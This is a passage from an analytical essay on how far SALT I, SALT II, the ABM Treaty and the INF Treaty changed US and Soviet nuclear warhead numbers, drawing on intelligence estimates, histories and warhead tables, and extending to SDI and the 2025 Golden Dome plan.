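The United States was 91 missiles and bombers over the limit of 1,320, though still just within the overall limit. Each carried about eight to ten warheads, so keeping to SALT II would have meant giving up roughly 700 to 950 warheads. Dombey had estimated that the United States could have about 2,000 more warheads by 1990, for only $1.1 billion, if it kept its old Poseidon submarines and converted more bombers. It did convert more bombers. The Christian Science Monitor's *The 131st bomber won't be the most popular aircraft* reported a plan to convert 64 more, and the number of converted bombers rose from 130 to 189 by 1990. But the Navy cut its Poseidon missiles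 from 288 in early 1986 to 192 in 1990, although no limit was forcing it to do so any longer.

The Soviet Union stayed even closer to its old total. It had about 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers in 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, nearly the same as the 2,504 it had kept to before 1986. It kept replacing old weapons with new ones, and the CIA reported in a December 1988 estimate that Moscow had begun deploying two new silo-based missiles and its first missile carried by rail. The total does not show whether Moscow went over the inner limits on MIRVs. If it did, the extra warheads made little difference, because the Soviet force grew from 10,212 warheads in 1986 to 11,540 in 1989 and then began to shrink.

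### Was the forecasting error larger than the treaty's effect?

The agencies had expected about 12,000 Soviet warheads by 1990 within the limits. A straight line from 10,000 in 1986 gives about 11,500 for 1989, almost exactly what Norris and Cochran counted. The same method gives 11,500 to 13,000 without the limits. So for three years after the limits lapsed, the Soviet force grew as the agencies had expected it to grow with the limits in place. Norris and Cochran's count is itself an estimate, so the match is less impressive than it looks, but the count shows no sign of a surge.

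These years are a weak test of SALT II's effect. The September assessment allowed for no difference in 1990 even if Moscow was preparing to expand, so a force of 11,540 in 1989 is consistent both with the treaty having done nothing and with it being about to prevent several thousand warheads.

The agencies expected more than 14,000 Soviet warheads by 1995 within the SALT II limits, but there were 8,032 at the end of 1994. That error of about 6,000 is as large as the biggest effect the September assessment implied for the treaty. Most of it came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had nothing to do with SALT II. The error therefore does not show that the analysts misjudged what the treaty would prevent, though it does mean that nobody can check their estimate.

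Some of the uncertainty came from the forecasts themselves. The top of the CIA's forecast range without limits fell from 21,000 in June 1985 to 19,000 in April 1986. If the force within the limits is 14,000 in both cases, the largest implied effect of the limits fell from 7,000 to 5,000.

The agencies also wrongly assumed that Moscow would see little chance of new limits. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and were already negotiating START. A government that expects a new ceiling might hold back because it would soon have to scrap extra missiles, or build more to have something to trade. Either way, the Soviet Union was still choosing its forces after 1986 with arms control in prospect. Its restraint is evidence that SALT II was not the only thing holding it back, but weaker evidence of what it would have done if both sides had given up on treaties.

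SALT II might still have been useful as insurance. If there was a one-in-four chance that Moscow would have expanded its arsenal without the treaty, and the expansion would have added 3,500 warheads, the middle of the range, then the limits reduced the expected Soviet arsenal in 1996 by about 900 warheads. If the chance was one in ten, the expected reduction was 350. Perle's testimony implies a chance below one in ten. The intelligence agencies gave no probability and wrote only that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand.

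## Did negotiating limits lead either side to build more?

Estimates that credit SALT I and SALT II with small savings assume that the talks added no weapons. Schelling doubted this, complaining in a 1985 article that it often looked as if "it is the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, revisits the article in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

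Schelling was probably right that negotiations encouraged a few American programmes, above all the long-range cruise missile, which Washington started partly as a bargaining chip and then kept. The evidence is much weaker for the Soviet Union. These American weapons came to at most about 2,300 warheads in the late 1980s, and probably only a few hundred of those were built because of the negotiations.

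### How talks could add weapons

| Mechanism | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A government funds a weapon to trade away, then keeps it (a bargaining chip) | Officials wanted the weapon mainly for the talks, and it survived them |
| A government promises weapons to its military or legislature in return for supporting a treaty | The sponsors set this condition and could not have got the money otherwise |
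| Limits push effort into weapons they leave out (substitution) | Work on those weapons grew after the limit, and nothing else explains the growth |

Bargaining chips can also make a treaty look more effective than it was. Suppose a country wants 10,000 warheads, but its leaders announce a plan for 12,000 so they can give up 2,000 in negotiations. If a treaty then sets a limit of 10,000, it seems to have prevented 2,000 warheads that the country never wanted. But if the talks fail and the legislature funds the larger force, the talks have added 2,000 warheads.

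MIRVs account for most of the warhead growth under SALT I, but both sides were developing them before the agreement, so they are poor evidence that its limits pushed either side to build other weapons instead. The cruise missile is a more likely example, because SALT I did not limit it and the American programme began just after the signing.

### The weapons Laird asked for in 1972

In June 1972, within a month of the SALT I signing, Laird asked for a new strategic cruise missile and faster work on Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. Huisken (1980) writes in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* that Laird had become convinced that the Soviet Union wanted strategic superiority, and that he hoped to show that the United States would match its pace. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration also pressed on with the MX missile and the B-1 bomber, partly to win over conservatives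 and partly to secure the Pentagon's approval of the agreements.

The Joint Chiefs had a similar concern. In an interview for WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*, a speaker describing their position recalls that they worried about whether the Soviets would comply with the proposed limits on missile defence and whether the United States would go on building.

The Navy already had the Trident project before this bargain, which could have sped it up but did not create it. The administration's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), from the month of the signing, include the assurance that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV) or can do (ULMS)". ULMS was the earlier name for Trident.

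Laird also had reasons to ask for money regardless of the treaty. Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, describes how the president and Congress were both clamping down on military spending in response to the Vietnam War. Laird saw limiting congressional cuts as one of his main tasks, and SALT I was a good time for him to ask for weapons he already wanted.

He might still have got less without SALT. In August 1969 the Senate had split 50–50 on Safeguard, Nixon's missile defence system, and the vice president broke the tie. In Cameron's account, which draws on Maurer's work, combining arms control with new programmes defused much of the hostility to strategic weapons that followed Vietnam. If so, SALT helped secure funding for the next generation of American weapons. But without the freeze, the Pentagon could have pointed to an uncapped Soviet launcher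 total, which might have persuaded Congress just as well. The agreement probably affected the timing of Trident more than its eventual size.

Two later treaties also test the promise mechanism. One is SALT II, which Trachtenberg lists among the agreements that administrations called safe only if Congress also paid for new weapons. The Senate never approved the treaty. If the new weapons had been needed only to win ratification, the case for them should have ended when ratification failed. Instead, Reagan continued and expanded the buildup that Carter had begun.

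New START is a clearer case of a treaty that came with a promise to spend. Cooper's *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (CSBA, 2025) reports that the Obama administration accepted the need to modernise the arsenal in response to concerns in Congress. That modernisation mostly replaced old weapons with similar numbers of new ones, so the promise raised costs without adding many warheads.

### The cruise missile

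The cruise missile meets more of the conditions for a bargaining chip than any other weapon of the period. Huisken finds that neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had a well-defined or convincing reason for it. Foster worried that advanced Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might be able to shoot down ballistic missile warheads, and thought a small, low-flying weapon would make retaliation more certain.

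The talks gave the United States another reason to acquire cruise missiles. Early in SALT I, the Soviet Union refused to discuss these weapons, which its navy already had. American officials concluded that Moscow had little incentive to change its mind until the United States had comparable missiles. Huisken considers the strategic threat from the Soviet missiles quite marginal, but says officials may have taken it seriously because many Americans lived in coastal cities and the country's air defences were weak.

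By early 1975 the American cruise missile had worked as a bargaining chip, in that Moscow was deeply concerned about it. Washington was still unsure what to use it for, so this would have been a good time to trade it. But the armed services and the NATO allies were coming to see how useful it was. It could fit in a torpedo tube and was about as visible on radar as a seagull. It navigated by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, and its expected accuracy was 100 to 300 feet after flights that in tests exceeded 2,000 miles. As enthusiasm for the missile grew, American negotiators had less and less freedom to accept limits on it.

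The missile also changed roles. In 1976 the Pentagon redirected the submarine version towards a regional war, mainly in Europe, and in 1977 it began developing a ground-launched version, which NATO included in its 1979 decision to deploy missiles while negotiating. The strategic role went to B-52 bombers carrying the air-launched version. This role became much more important after Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, because officials could then present a large force of air-launched cruise missiles as an answer to the Soviet threat to American land-based missiles. Arms control helped to start the cruise missile programme, but cancelling the B-1 did more to expand it.

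Asman, the Heritage Foundation critic, instead lists cruise missiles among the weapons that SALT held back. Both claims can be true of different periods. The talks gave officials a reason to start the programme in 1972, and the SALT II ceiling later limited how many bombers could carry the missiles without cuts elsewhere. After Reagan abandoned that ceiling in 1986, the Air Force converted dozens more bombers. This suggests the missiles were more than a bargaining chip, although they could still have been useful in the START talks, which were under way.

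### Soviet responses

A bargaining chip can add weapons on the other side too. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had been testing an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles. Huisken dates the Soviet commitment to new cruise missiles to 1975 or 1976, three or four years after the American announcement. He thinks American officials probably considered what the strategic balance would be once both sides had such weapons, but he finds no evidence that this influenced their decisions. The United States cut back its air defences in the early 1970s, and whether they were adequate played no visible part in the American debate over cruise missiles until late 1978.

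Huisken also argues that the SALT II counting rules virtually assured that Moscow would modernise its bombers, because only bombers with long-range cruise missiles could fill the last 120 places under the limit of 1,320. Kissinger had predicted in 1974 that Moscow would probably give up its bombers altogether to fit under a general ceiling. Negotiators were discussing the counting rules from September 1977, but by Huisken's own dating the Soviet cruise missile programme began before those rules. The rules therefore did not cause the programme, though they may have affected how many bombers Moscow wanted.

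Critics also blamed SALT I for Soviet improvements. In 1972 testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, a witness argued that the agreements seemed to encourage the normal improvements expected in Soviet forces. But work on two of the three main new Soviet land-based missiles began before the signing, which counts against this claim. No Soviet document in the Kataev papers, as Podvig describes them, shows Moscow building a missile to trade it away in negotiations. The papers cover only part of the Soviet government's decisions, so they cannot rule this out.

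### Chips that governments did trade

Nixon wanted as many programmes as possible under way when the talks began, and he hoped Safeguard would give him the leverage to stop the Soviet offensive buildup. His administration had planned about a dozen Safeguard sites, but the ABM Treaty allowed two, later reduced to one.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that officials' willingness to trade Safeguard depended on whether they expected Congress to fund it. By the autumn of 1969, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, doubted that Congress would pay for the full system, so they supported a strict limit that would also bind the Soviets. In the summer of 1970, the Senate seemed more willing to fund sites defending missile fields. Laird and Packard then regretted the offer, and in 1971 the Pentagon pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Officials may therefore be most willing to give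 up weapons that their own legislature would have stopped, in which case the trade does little to reduce their own side's buildup.

Reagan told Congress that he needed the MX missile partly as bargaining leverage, and the United States eventually deployed 50, each with ten warheads. Cooper credits START with ending MX production early and with cancelling both the plan to put the missile on trains and the Midgetman, a small mobile missile. These count as savings only if the government would otherwise have built the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they existed for bargaining. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build them.

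Cooper argues that the American buildup gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, so a temporary increase in weapons could lead to a larger cut. Amy Woolf, a former congressional analyst whose reply he quotes, points out that the Soviet Union had other reasons to negotiate, including its budget and domestic politics. Cooper accepts that these mattered but considers the leverage from the buildup more important. If he is right, the talks could have raised the American arsenal in 1985 and lowered it in 1995.

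### Would the same weapons have had sponsors anyway?

Krepon explains the buildup largely without reference to negotiations. He writes that leaders listened to weapons laboratories, the armed services and missile manufacturers, who would have wanted new weapons with or without talks. In a foreword to *Milestones in Strategic Arms Control, 1945–2000* (Smith and Hall 2002), an Air Force colonel describes his service as slow to learn that it should help shape American negotiating positions. So for some of this period, at least one major sponsor of new weapons was not making full use of the talks.

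The need to reassure allies, which Cameron emphasises, was another reason to build. Presidents would have had to reassure them even without SALT, because the Soviet Union was already catching up in launchers.

The American warhead count does not fit the idea that negotiations were the main cause of the buildup. The figures below are the totals for deployed strategic warheads in Norris and Cochran's tables, divided by the number of years.

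| Period | American warheads added per year | Soviet warheads added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–72 | about 510 | about 220 |
| 1972–79 | about 420 | about 590 |
| 1979–86 | about 230 | about 500 |
| 1986–89 | about 30 | about 440 |

American growth was fastest before the first agreement and slowed in each later period. The Soviet figures fit Schelling's description more closely, since growth more than doubled after SALT I, but the missiles behind that increase were already in development. The table is a rough test because weapons enter service years after governments approve them. A cruise missile that Laird proposed in 1972 would not appear in the table until the 1980s.

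It is hard to test whether either side cut programmes when talks ended, because the two governments were negotiating about something for most of the period after 1969. The clearest interruption lasted from November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out, until January 1985, when the two sides agreed to resume. The United States kept its main strategic programmes going throughout.

Reagan's first years in office offer some evidence in the same direction. Cameron writes that the administration at first seemed to prefer building weapons to negotiating, until protests in the United States and Western Europe helped push it back towards talks. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, it also responded to the backlash by redefining strategic stability so that its new weapons appeared stabilizing. Negotiating may have made the buildup easier to defend, but Reagan had wanted the buildup before the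 talks.

### How many warheads could the talks have added?

The next table gives a deliberately high estimate for the three American programmes that added strategic warheads. The estimate assumes that the 1972 request brought two Trident submarines into service sooner, and that each converted B-52 carried twelve cruise missiles in addition to its other weapons. Each MX replaced a Minuteman III that carried three warheads.

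| Programme | Calculation | Most it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Trident | 2 submarines × 192 warheads | 384 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles, 1986 | 130 bombers × 12 | 1,560 |
| MX | 50 missiles × 7 extra warheads | 350 |
| Total | | about 2,300 |

The total would be the effect of negotiations only if, without them, every one of these weapons would have arrived later or never been built. The history of each programme makes that very unlikely. If each programme had a one in four chance of depending on the negotiations in this way, the expected increase is about 570 warheads. Even that may be too high, because the United States might have kept more of its older weapons if it had not bought new ones.

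This is still large compared with what the SALT limits removed from the American arsenal. SALT I removed no American launchers, and the SALT II limits had removed 160 warheads by the end of 1986. On these figures, if there was even a one in fourteen chance that the talks led to the new weapons, the expected increase would offset that reduction. The American strategic force was therefore probably slightly larger in 1986 because of SALT, unless an unlimited Soviet launcher force would have led Washington to build even more. There is no comparable evidence that SALT enlarged the Soviet force, apart from the cruise missiles that followed the American ones.

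## Did the ABM Treaty prevent a race between missiles and defences?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed alongside the SALT I freeze in May 1972, limited weapons that shoot down missiles. It kept both countries' defences very small for thirty years, but it probably prevented no more than several hundred offensive warheads. Supporters had expected it to hold down warhead numbers because neither side would need extra warheads to get through the other's defences. However, the United States had already approved the warheads it wanted for overcoming a Soviet defence, and Congress might never have paid for a large American defence even without the treaty.

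### What the treaty allowed

The treaty allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of land-based missiles, with at most 100 interceptors (missiles that destroy incoming warheads) and 100 launchers at each site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that together they could not protect a whole region. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, since a large radar in the interior could have helped guide interceptors. Both sides also agreed not to develop defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

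In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut the limit from two sites each to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept the one protecting missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

### How defences could add warheads

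Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads aimed at a rival, and the rival builds 1,000 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying one warhead. The defence would destroy about 700 warheads, and 1,300 would get through. If the attacker thinks it needs 2,000 to get through, it has to add 700, all of which would arrive because the rival has no interceptors left to use against them. The rival could then buy another 1,000 interceptors, and the attacker another 700 warheads. After each round, both countries have spent more money and 2,000 warheads would still get through.

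This is the action-reaction argument. The result depends on several assumptions, including that the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead and that the attacker uses no decoys (light objects that look like warheads to a radar). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Warheads destroyed | Warheads the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 700 |
| The defender fires two interceptors at each warhead | 455 | 455 |
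| The attacker sends one convincing decoy with each warhead | 350 | 350 |
| The attacker fears that interceptors work nine times in ten | 700 | 900 |

In the last row, the attacker prepares for a better defence than the one that exists. It then has 2,900 warheads, of which 2,200 get through, so the defender faces a heavier attack than it did before it built the defence.

The argument also assumes that the attacker wants to replace the warheads that the defence would stop, which is most likely when the attacker has few. The same 1,000 interceptors would leave a country that had 1,000 warheads with only 300, while a country with 10,000 could lose 700 and still destroy every target it cared about.

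### What American officials expected

Robert McNamara applied this reasoning to two possible American systems in his late-1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Both would have covered the continental United States with long-range Spartan interceptors. The lighter system added short-range Sprint interceptors around 25 cities, and the heavier one added many more around 50. He estimated how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first.

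| American defence | Interceptors | Deaths if Moscow did not react | Soviet missiles added in response | Deaths if Moscow reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 million | – | – |
| Lighter | 2,300 | 15 million | 200 | 90 million |
| Heavier | 8,500 | 10 million | 650 | 75 million |

McNamara called it "most unrealistic" to assume that Moscow would not react, and concluded that a large defence would greatly increase both countries' spending without making either safer. But by his own figures, the heavier system would still have saved 25 million lives after the Soviet response. Someone who thought war was fairly likely and expected the interceptors to work could reasonably have wanted to buy it.

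His cost estimates were also less one-sided than the conclusion. If Soviet leaders believed that being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset each dollar of American defence with 25 cents of new missiles. If they thought they needed to be able to kill 66 million, it would cost them about $1.67. Whether offence was cheaper than defence therefore depended on how much destruction Moscow thought it needed to be able to inflict.

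In June 1967 McNamara explained the dangers of missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive. That September, McNamara warned that a heavy American system would strongly motivate the Soviets to enlarge their offensive forces enough to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech he announced a "thin" $5 billion defence against China. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted an expert at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Pentagon, who thought the decision was mainly diplomatic and gave Washington leverage in negotiations.

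### The case for a large effect

Before the treaty, both countries had plans for defences far larger than it allowed. McNamara's memorandum projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 3,250 long-range interceptors by mid-1976, and up to 1,500 short-range ones. He recommended a light American system with 935 interceptors. The next table applies the seven-in-ten rule to each plan.

| Planned or projected defence | Interceptors | Warheads the other side would need to add |
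|---|---|---|
| American, light | 935 | about 650 |
| American, 25 cities | 2,300 | about 1,600 |
| American, 50 cities | 8,500 | about 6,000 |
| Soviet, low projection for 1976 | 800 | about 560 |
| Soviet, high projection for 1976 | 4,750 | about 3,300 |

If each new missile carried eight or nine warheads, these figures are roughly consistent with McNamara's forecast of the Soviet response. Assuming the largest plans for both sides, the treaty would have prevented more than 9,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had only 2,550 deployed strategic warheads in 1972, so the American plans would have mattered a good deal to it.

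There is also good evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet defences. The year before he wrote the memorandum, McNamara persuaded Congress to fund the Poseidon submarine missile and the Minuteman III with three MIRVs, partly in case the Soviet Union deployed a full-scale defence. In late 1966 the only Soviet system definitely meant to stop missiles was under construction around Moscow, with six active sites and 96 launchers planned. But McNamara wrote that American planners had to assume the main Soviet cities would have defences by the early 1970s.

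### The case against

The ABM Treaty came too late to prevent the American reaction to Soviet defences. In 1966 McNamara projected that the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads by mid-1976, a force sized partly to overwhelm those defences. The treaty later limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, and then to 100, but the United States still had 7,232 missile warheads in 1979. Limiting defences removed the main public argument for MIRVs but did not reduce their number, and after the proposed MIRV ban failed, no agreement prevented their deployment.

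Soviet warheads also multiplied without a large American defence to overcome. McNamara projected that the Soviet Union would have 1,083 to 1,608 missile warheads in 1976 if the United States built no defence. By that year the Soviets had about 2,500 on land-based missiles alone. The forecast was poor for several reasons, but the buildup clearly did not depend on American interceptors.

The defences might not have worked. By late 1966 the Sprint had been tested six times, with one complete success, two partial successes and three failures, and the Spartan was still only a design. McNamara thought engineers would never fully solve the problem of telling warheads from decoys. Either side's warheads could also blind the defence's radars by exploding high in the atmosphere. Nobody had shown that computers could be programmed for every kind of attack.

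The Soviet system had similar weaknesses. It relied on mechanically steered radars, a type American engineers had already abandoned because it could track too few targets. American intelligence thought the system would do well against a small attack on Moscow by the missiles then in service but could not cope with a very heavy one. It also did not cover every direction from which American submarines could fire.

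If engineers on both sides had kept running into these problems, there may have been little defence for the treaty to prevent. Funding was also an obstacle, since the Senate's tied vote on Safeguard in 1969 covered only the system's first phase.

Defences can also reduce the demand for offensive weapons. In the worst case McNamara considered, a Soviet attack in 1974 would have left only 90 Minuteman missiles, or 280 with the light system in place. He described such a defence as a partial substitute for building more offensive missiles. By limiting such defences to a single missile field, the treaty may have strengthened the argument for later weapons such as the MX.

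The evidence supports a small estimate of the treaty's effect on the buildup. Congress was very unlikely to approve the heavier American systems, so the estimate rests on the light one. If the United States had built all 935 interceptors and 70% of them had worked, the Soviet Union would have needed about 650 more warheads to restore its attack. Even that may be too high, because about a third of the interceptors would have protected missile silos rather than cities. Most of the extra warheads on the American side already existed or were on order.

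### Why the Nixon administration signed

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer shows that American officials supported the treaty for incompatible reasons, which makes it hard to say what they would have built without it. Johnson had wanted a treaty partly so that he could avoid the cost of a defence without conservatives attacking him for unilateral restraint. Nixon had promised conservative voters that he would restore American superiority. Laird and Packard, who ran his Pentagon, thought that American strengths in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a defence that the Soviet Union could not match. Rogers, the secretary of state, and Smith, the chief negotiator, considered any such system dangerous and wanted a ban.

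Laird and Packard had accepted low limits only because they doubted that Congress would pay for more, and a later proposal shows that they still wanted a larger defence. In 1971 the Pentagon suggested placing several short-range interceptors beside each missile silo. This would have meant thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, while the Soviet Union stayed limited to its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

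The Pentagon won some concessions. The United States kept the right to deploy a base and to test interceptors, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify. The treaty banned testing "exotic" technologies but allowed research on them. American officials who wanted a military advantage also insisted on the withdrawal clause, over objections from Smith's side and the Soviets. They saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. If so, the treaty postponed part of the competition, as the Pentagon expected.

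### The Strategic Defense Initiative as a partial test

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. It aimed to develop ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. His administration argued that the text of the ABM Treaty allowed it to test some of the new technologies, but they were not ready for testing or deployment before he left office, and the treaty survived. SDI is therefore evidence of how a rival responds to the prospect of a large defence, but not to a deployed one.

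*Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (Podvig) reconstructs the Soviet response from the Kataev papers. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons. They consisted mostly of existing projects under new names, and the decision committed the government to research but not to deployment. The best-known project, the Skif space laser, had begun in 1976. After 1985 its managers rushed to launch a test craft without a working laser. In early 1987 officials cancelled most of the craft's planned experiments because they would have undermined the Soviet position in arms talks. The craft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on the project stopped within months.

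The second response came after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, asked for ways to defeat an American defence. By July 1987 the military and industry had a list of fairly cheap ones, including missiles that burned their fuel faster, better decoys, gliding warheads and weapons to attack American satellites.

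A space-based interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are still burning destroys every warhead on board, which could mean ten with a single shot. Soviet engineers studied a design that gave the SS-18 eight separate second stages. The missile would split into eight targets early in its flight, so each interceptor would destroy only a small part of the load.

The Soviet Union deployed none of these missile countermeasures. Officials had designed them for use only if talks on reductions failed or if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Officials did deploy an improved anti-satellite weapon in April 1991, but retired it in 1993.

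The Soviet response fits the idea that defences provoke a reaction, but the Soviets planned mostly to change the design of their missiles. Podvig found that the leadership was extremely reluctant to answer SDI by enlarging its offensive forces. It already had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, so it could tolerate losing some. The warheads it added between 1986 and 1989 came from a modernisation cycle that had begun around 1983.

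The prospect of missile defences had a clearer effect on arms reductions. Soviet leaders did not want to cut offensive weapons while American defences were unlimited, and were prepared to wait. By late 1987 they had stopped insisting on limits to SDI, partly because they were confident that they could defeat it. SDI therefore delayed an agreement for a year or so, and might have done so for longer if the Soviet Union had not found cheap countermeasures. Podvig concludes that SDI was an obstacle to disarmament. This supports a more indirect case for the ABM Treaty, that limits on defences made it easier to agree on cuts in offensive weapons.

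The documents give little support to the rival view that SDI helped to win the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a competition it could not afford. The Soviet military and defence industry did not assess SDI in detail until about 1985, by which time the two countries had agreed to resume talks. Most of the Soviet responses never got past paper studies, so they cannot have added much to Soviet defence spending.

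### What happened after the United States left

By the late 1990s many American officials thought missile defence was ready for serious testing and that countries with small missile forces, such as North Korea, were becoming a threat. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

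After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, its warhead stockpile halved by 2009, and Russia's deployed strategic force shrank by more than a third between 2010 and 2014. Under the simplest form of the action-reaction argument, warheads should have increased. Russia has added about 200 warheads since 2014, too small a change to attribute to missile defence with any confidence. START II collapsed at about the time of the withdrawal, but the two countries went on to sign the Moscow Treaty and New START.

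The fall is weak evidence against the argument, because the American defence stayed small. Officials told the Senate in April 2026 that the national system was limited and could not effectively counter Chinese or Russian hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The 100 interceptors that the treaty allowed would stop 70 warheads if each worked seven times in ten, or about 4 percent of Russia's deployed force in 2014. Russia would have little reason to add warheads in response. It was also shrinking its forces for economic reasons, and from 2011 a treaty capped them.

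Russia responded to the American withdrawal mainly by developing new delivery systems, as the Soviet Union had planned to do in the 1980s. In February 2004 it tested a gliding warhead, which stays in the atmosphere for most of its flight to avoid detection and interception, and presented it as an answer to American defences. But the project had begun in 1987 as a response to SDI, and the warhead had flown twice in 1990, while the ABM Treaty was in force. The withdrawal may have revived the project or brought it more money, but did not start it. Kurdistan24's *Putin Vows New Missiles Capable of Penetrating All Global Defense Systems* reports President Putin's promise of missiles able to get through any present or future defence. That promise calls for the same caution, because governments have reasons to describe weapons they already wanted as a response to another country's weapons.

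After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, it was free to build a national missile defence but built only a limited one. This suggests that cost and technology, as well as the treaty, had been holding it back, which gives some support to the view that the treaty had little to prevent. The evidence is less informative about 1972, when the rival was the Soviet Union and the Pentagon was proposing thousands of interceptors.

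### The missile defence plan of 2025

A larger test may come from Golden Dome, a defence against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles that President Trump announced on 20 May 2025. Its purpose includes defeating "large missile barrages", according to Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*. That goes well beyond stopping a few North Korean missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), which supports the project, says Congress has identified close to $24 billion to begin the work in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over two decades, Kurdistan24 reports.

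Russia and China have used the language of the ABM Treaty in their objections. In January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said the project contradicted the link between offensive and defensive arms that New START's preamble recognised, according to TASS's *Medvedev points to growing strategic sphere problems due to US actions*. New START expired the following month, so no treaty now stops Russia from adding warheads in response.

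Supporters of Golden Dome dispute that it would start a race. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the project an evolutionary step and says that Russia and China have been steadily building their own defences. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts an arms race that warhead counts cannot adequately measure, because it will include space-based interceptors and anti-satellite weapons.

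Golden Dome has not yet produced a defence that could settle the question. Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the Pentagon was still choosing companies to develop the space-based interceptors, and had excluded SpaceX and four others from parts of the competition. If the finished system could make 1,000 shots at a Russian attack, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping one warhead, it would stop about 700 warheads, or about 40 percent of those Russia now deploys. It would need many more than 1,000 interceptors in orbit, because at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth.

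China has a smaller force and would lose a larger share of it to the same defence, so by the action-reaction argument it has the stronger reason to respond. But it was already expanding its arsenal before Trump announced Golden Dome, so it will be hard to tell how many of its new warheads are a response to the plan.

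## What did the INF Treaty remove that would otherwise have stayed?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty probably removed about 2,000 deployed warheads that the two sides would otherwise still have had in May 1991, when they destroyed the last of the banned missiles. The SALT agreements had capped offensive forces at or near the levels both sides had already reached. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, made them destroy a whole class of missiles that they were still deploying. There is a stronger case that it reduced nuclear forces than there is for any earlier agreement. But those warheads were a small share of the two arsenals, and both governments might have withdrawn many of the missiles a year or two later anyway.

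### What the two sides destroyed

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. It covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The State Department's *Milestones* describes it as the first treaty that required the destruction of existing weapons instead of limiting future ones.

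The two sides had three years to destroy the banned missiles, and by the deadline of 1 June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker give the numbers by type in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*.

| Missile | Side | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet | 654 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet | 155 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet | 80 |
| SS-12 | Soviet | 718 |
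| SS-23 | Soviet | 239 |
| Pershing II | American | 234 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | American | 443 |
| Pershing IA | American | 169 |
| Total | | 2,692 |

NATO worried most about the SS-20, a road-mobile Soviet missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres. It carried three warheads, while the SS-4 and SS-5 it was replacing carried one each.

The INF Treaty's inspections were far more intrusive than anything in the SALT agreements, which each side had checked mainly by satellite. In March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the United States would accept. The final treaty gave each side 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Each side could also watch the other destroy its missiles. By June 1994 American inspectors had carried out 749 inspections in the former Soviet Union, and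 Soviet and Russian inspectors had carried out 554 at American sites, according to a table from the Federation of American Scientists.

These inspections remove one source of error from estimates of the treaty's effect. Historians still argue about how many warheads the Soviet Union had under SALT, but no SS-20s were left after May 1991. The only uncertainty is how many would have remained without the treaty.

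### What each side would have kept

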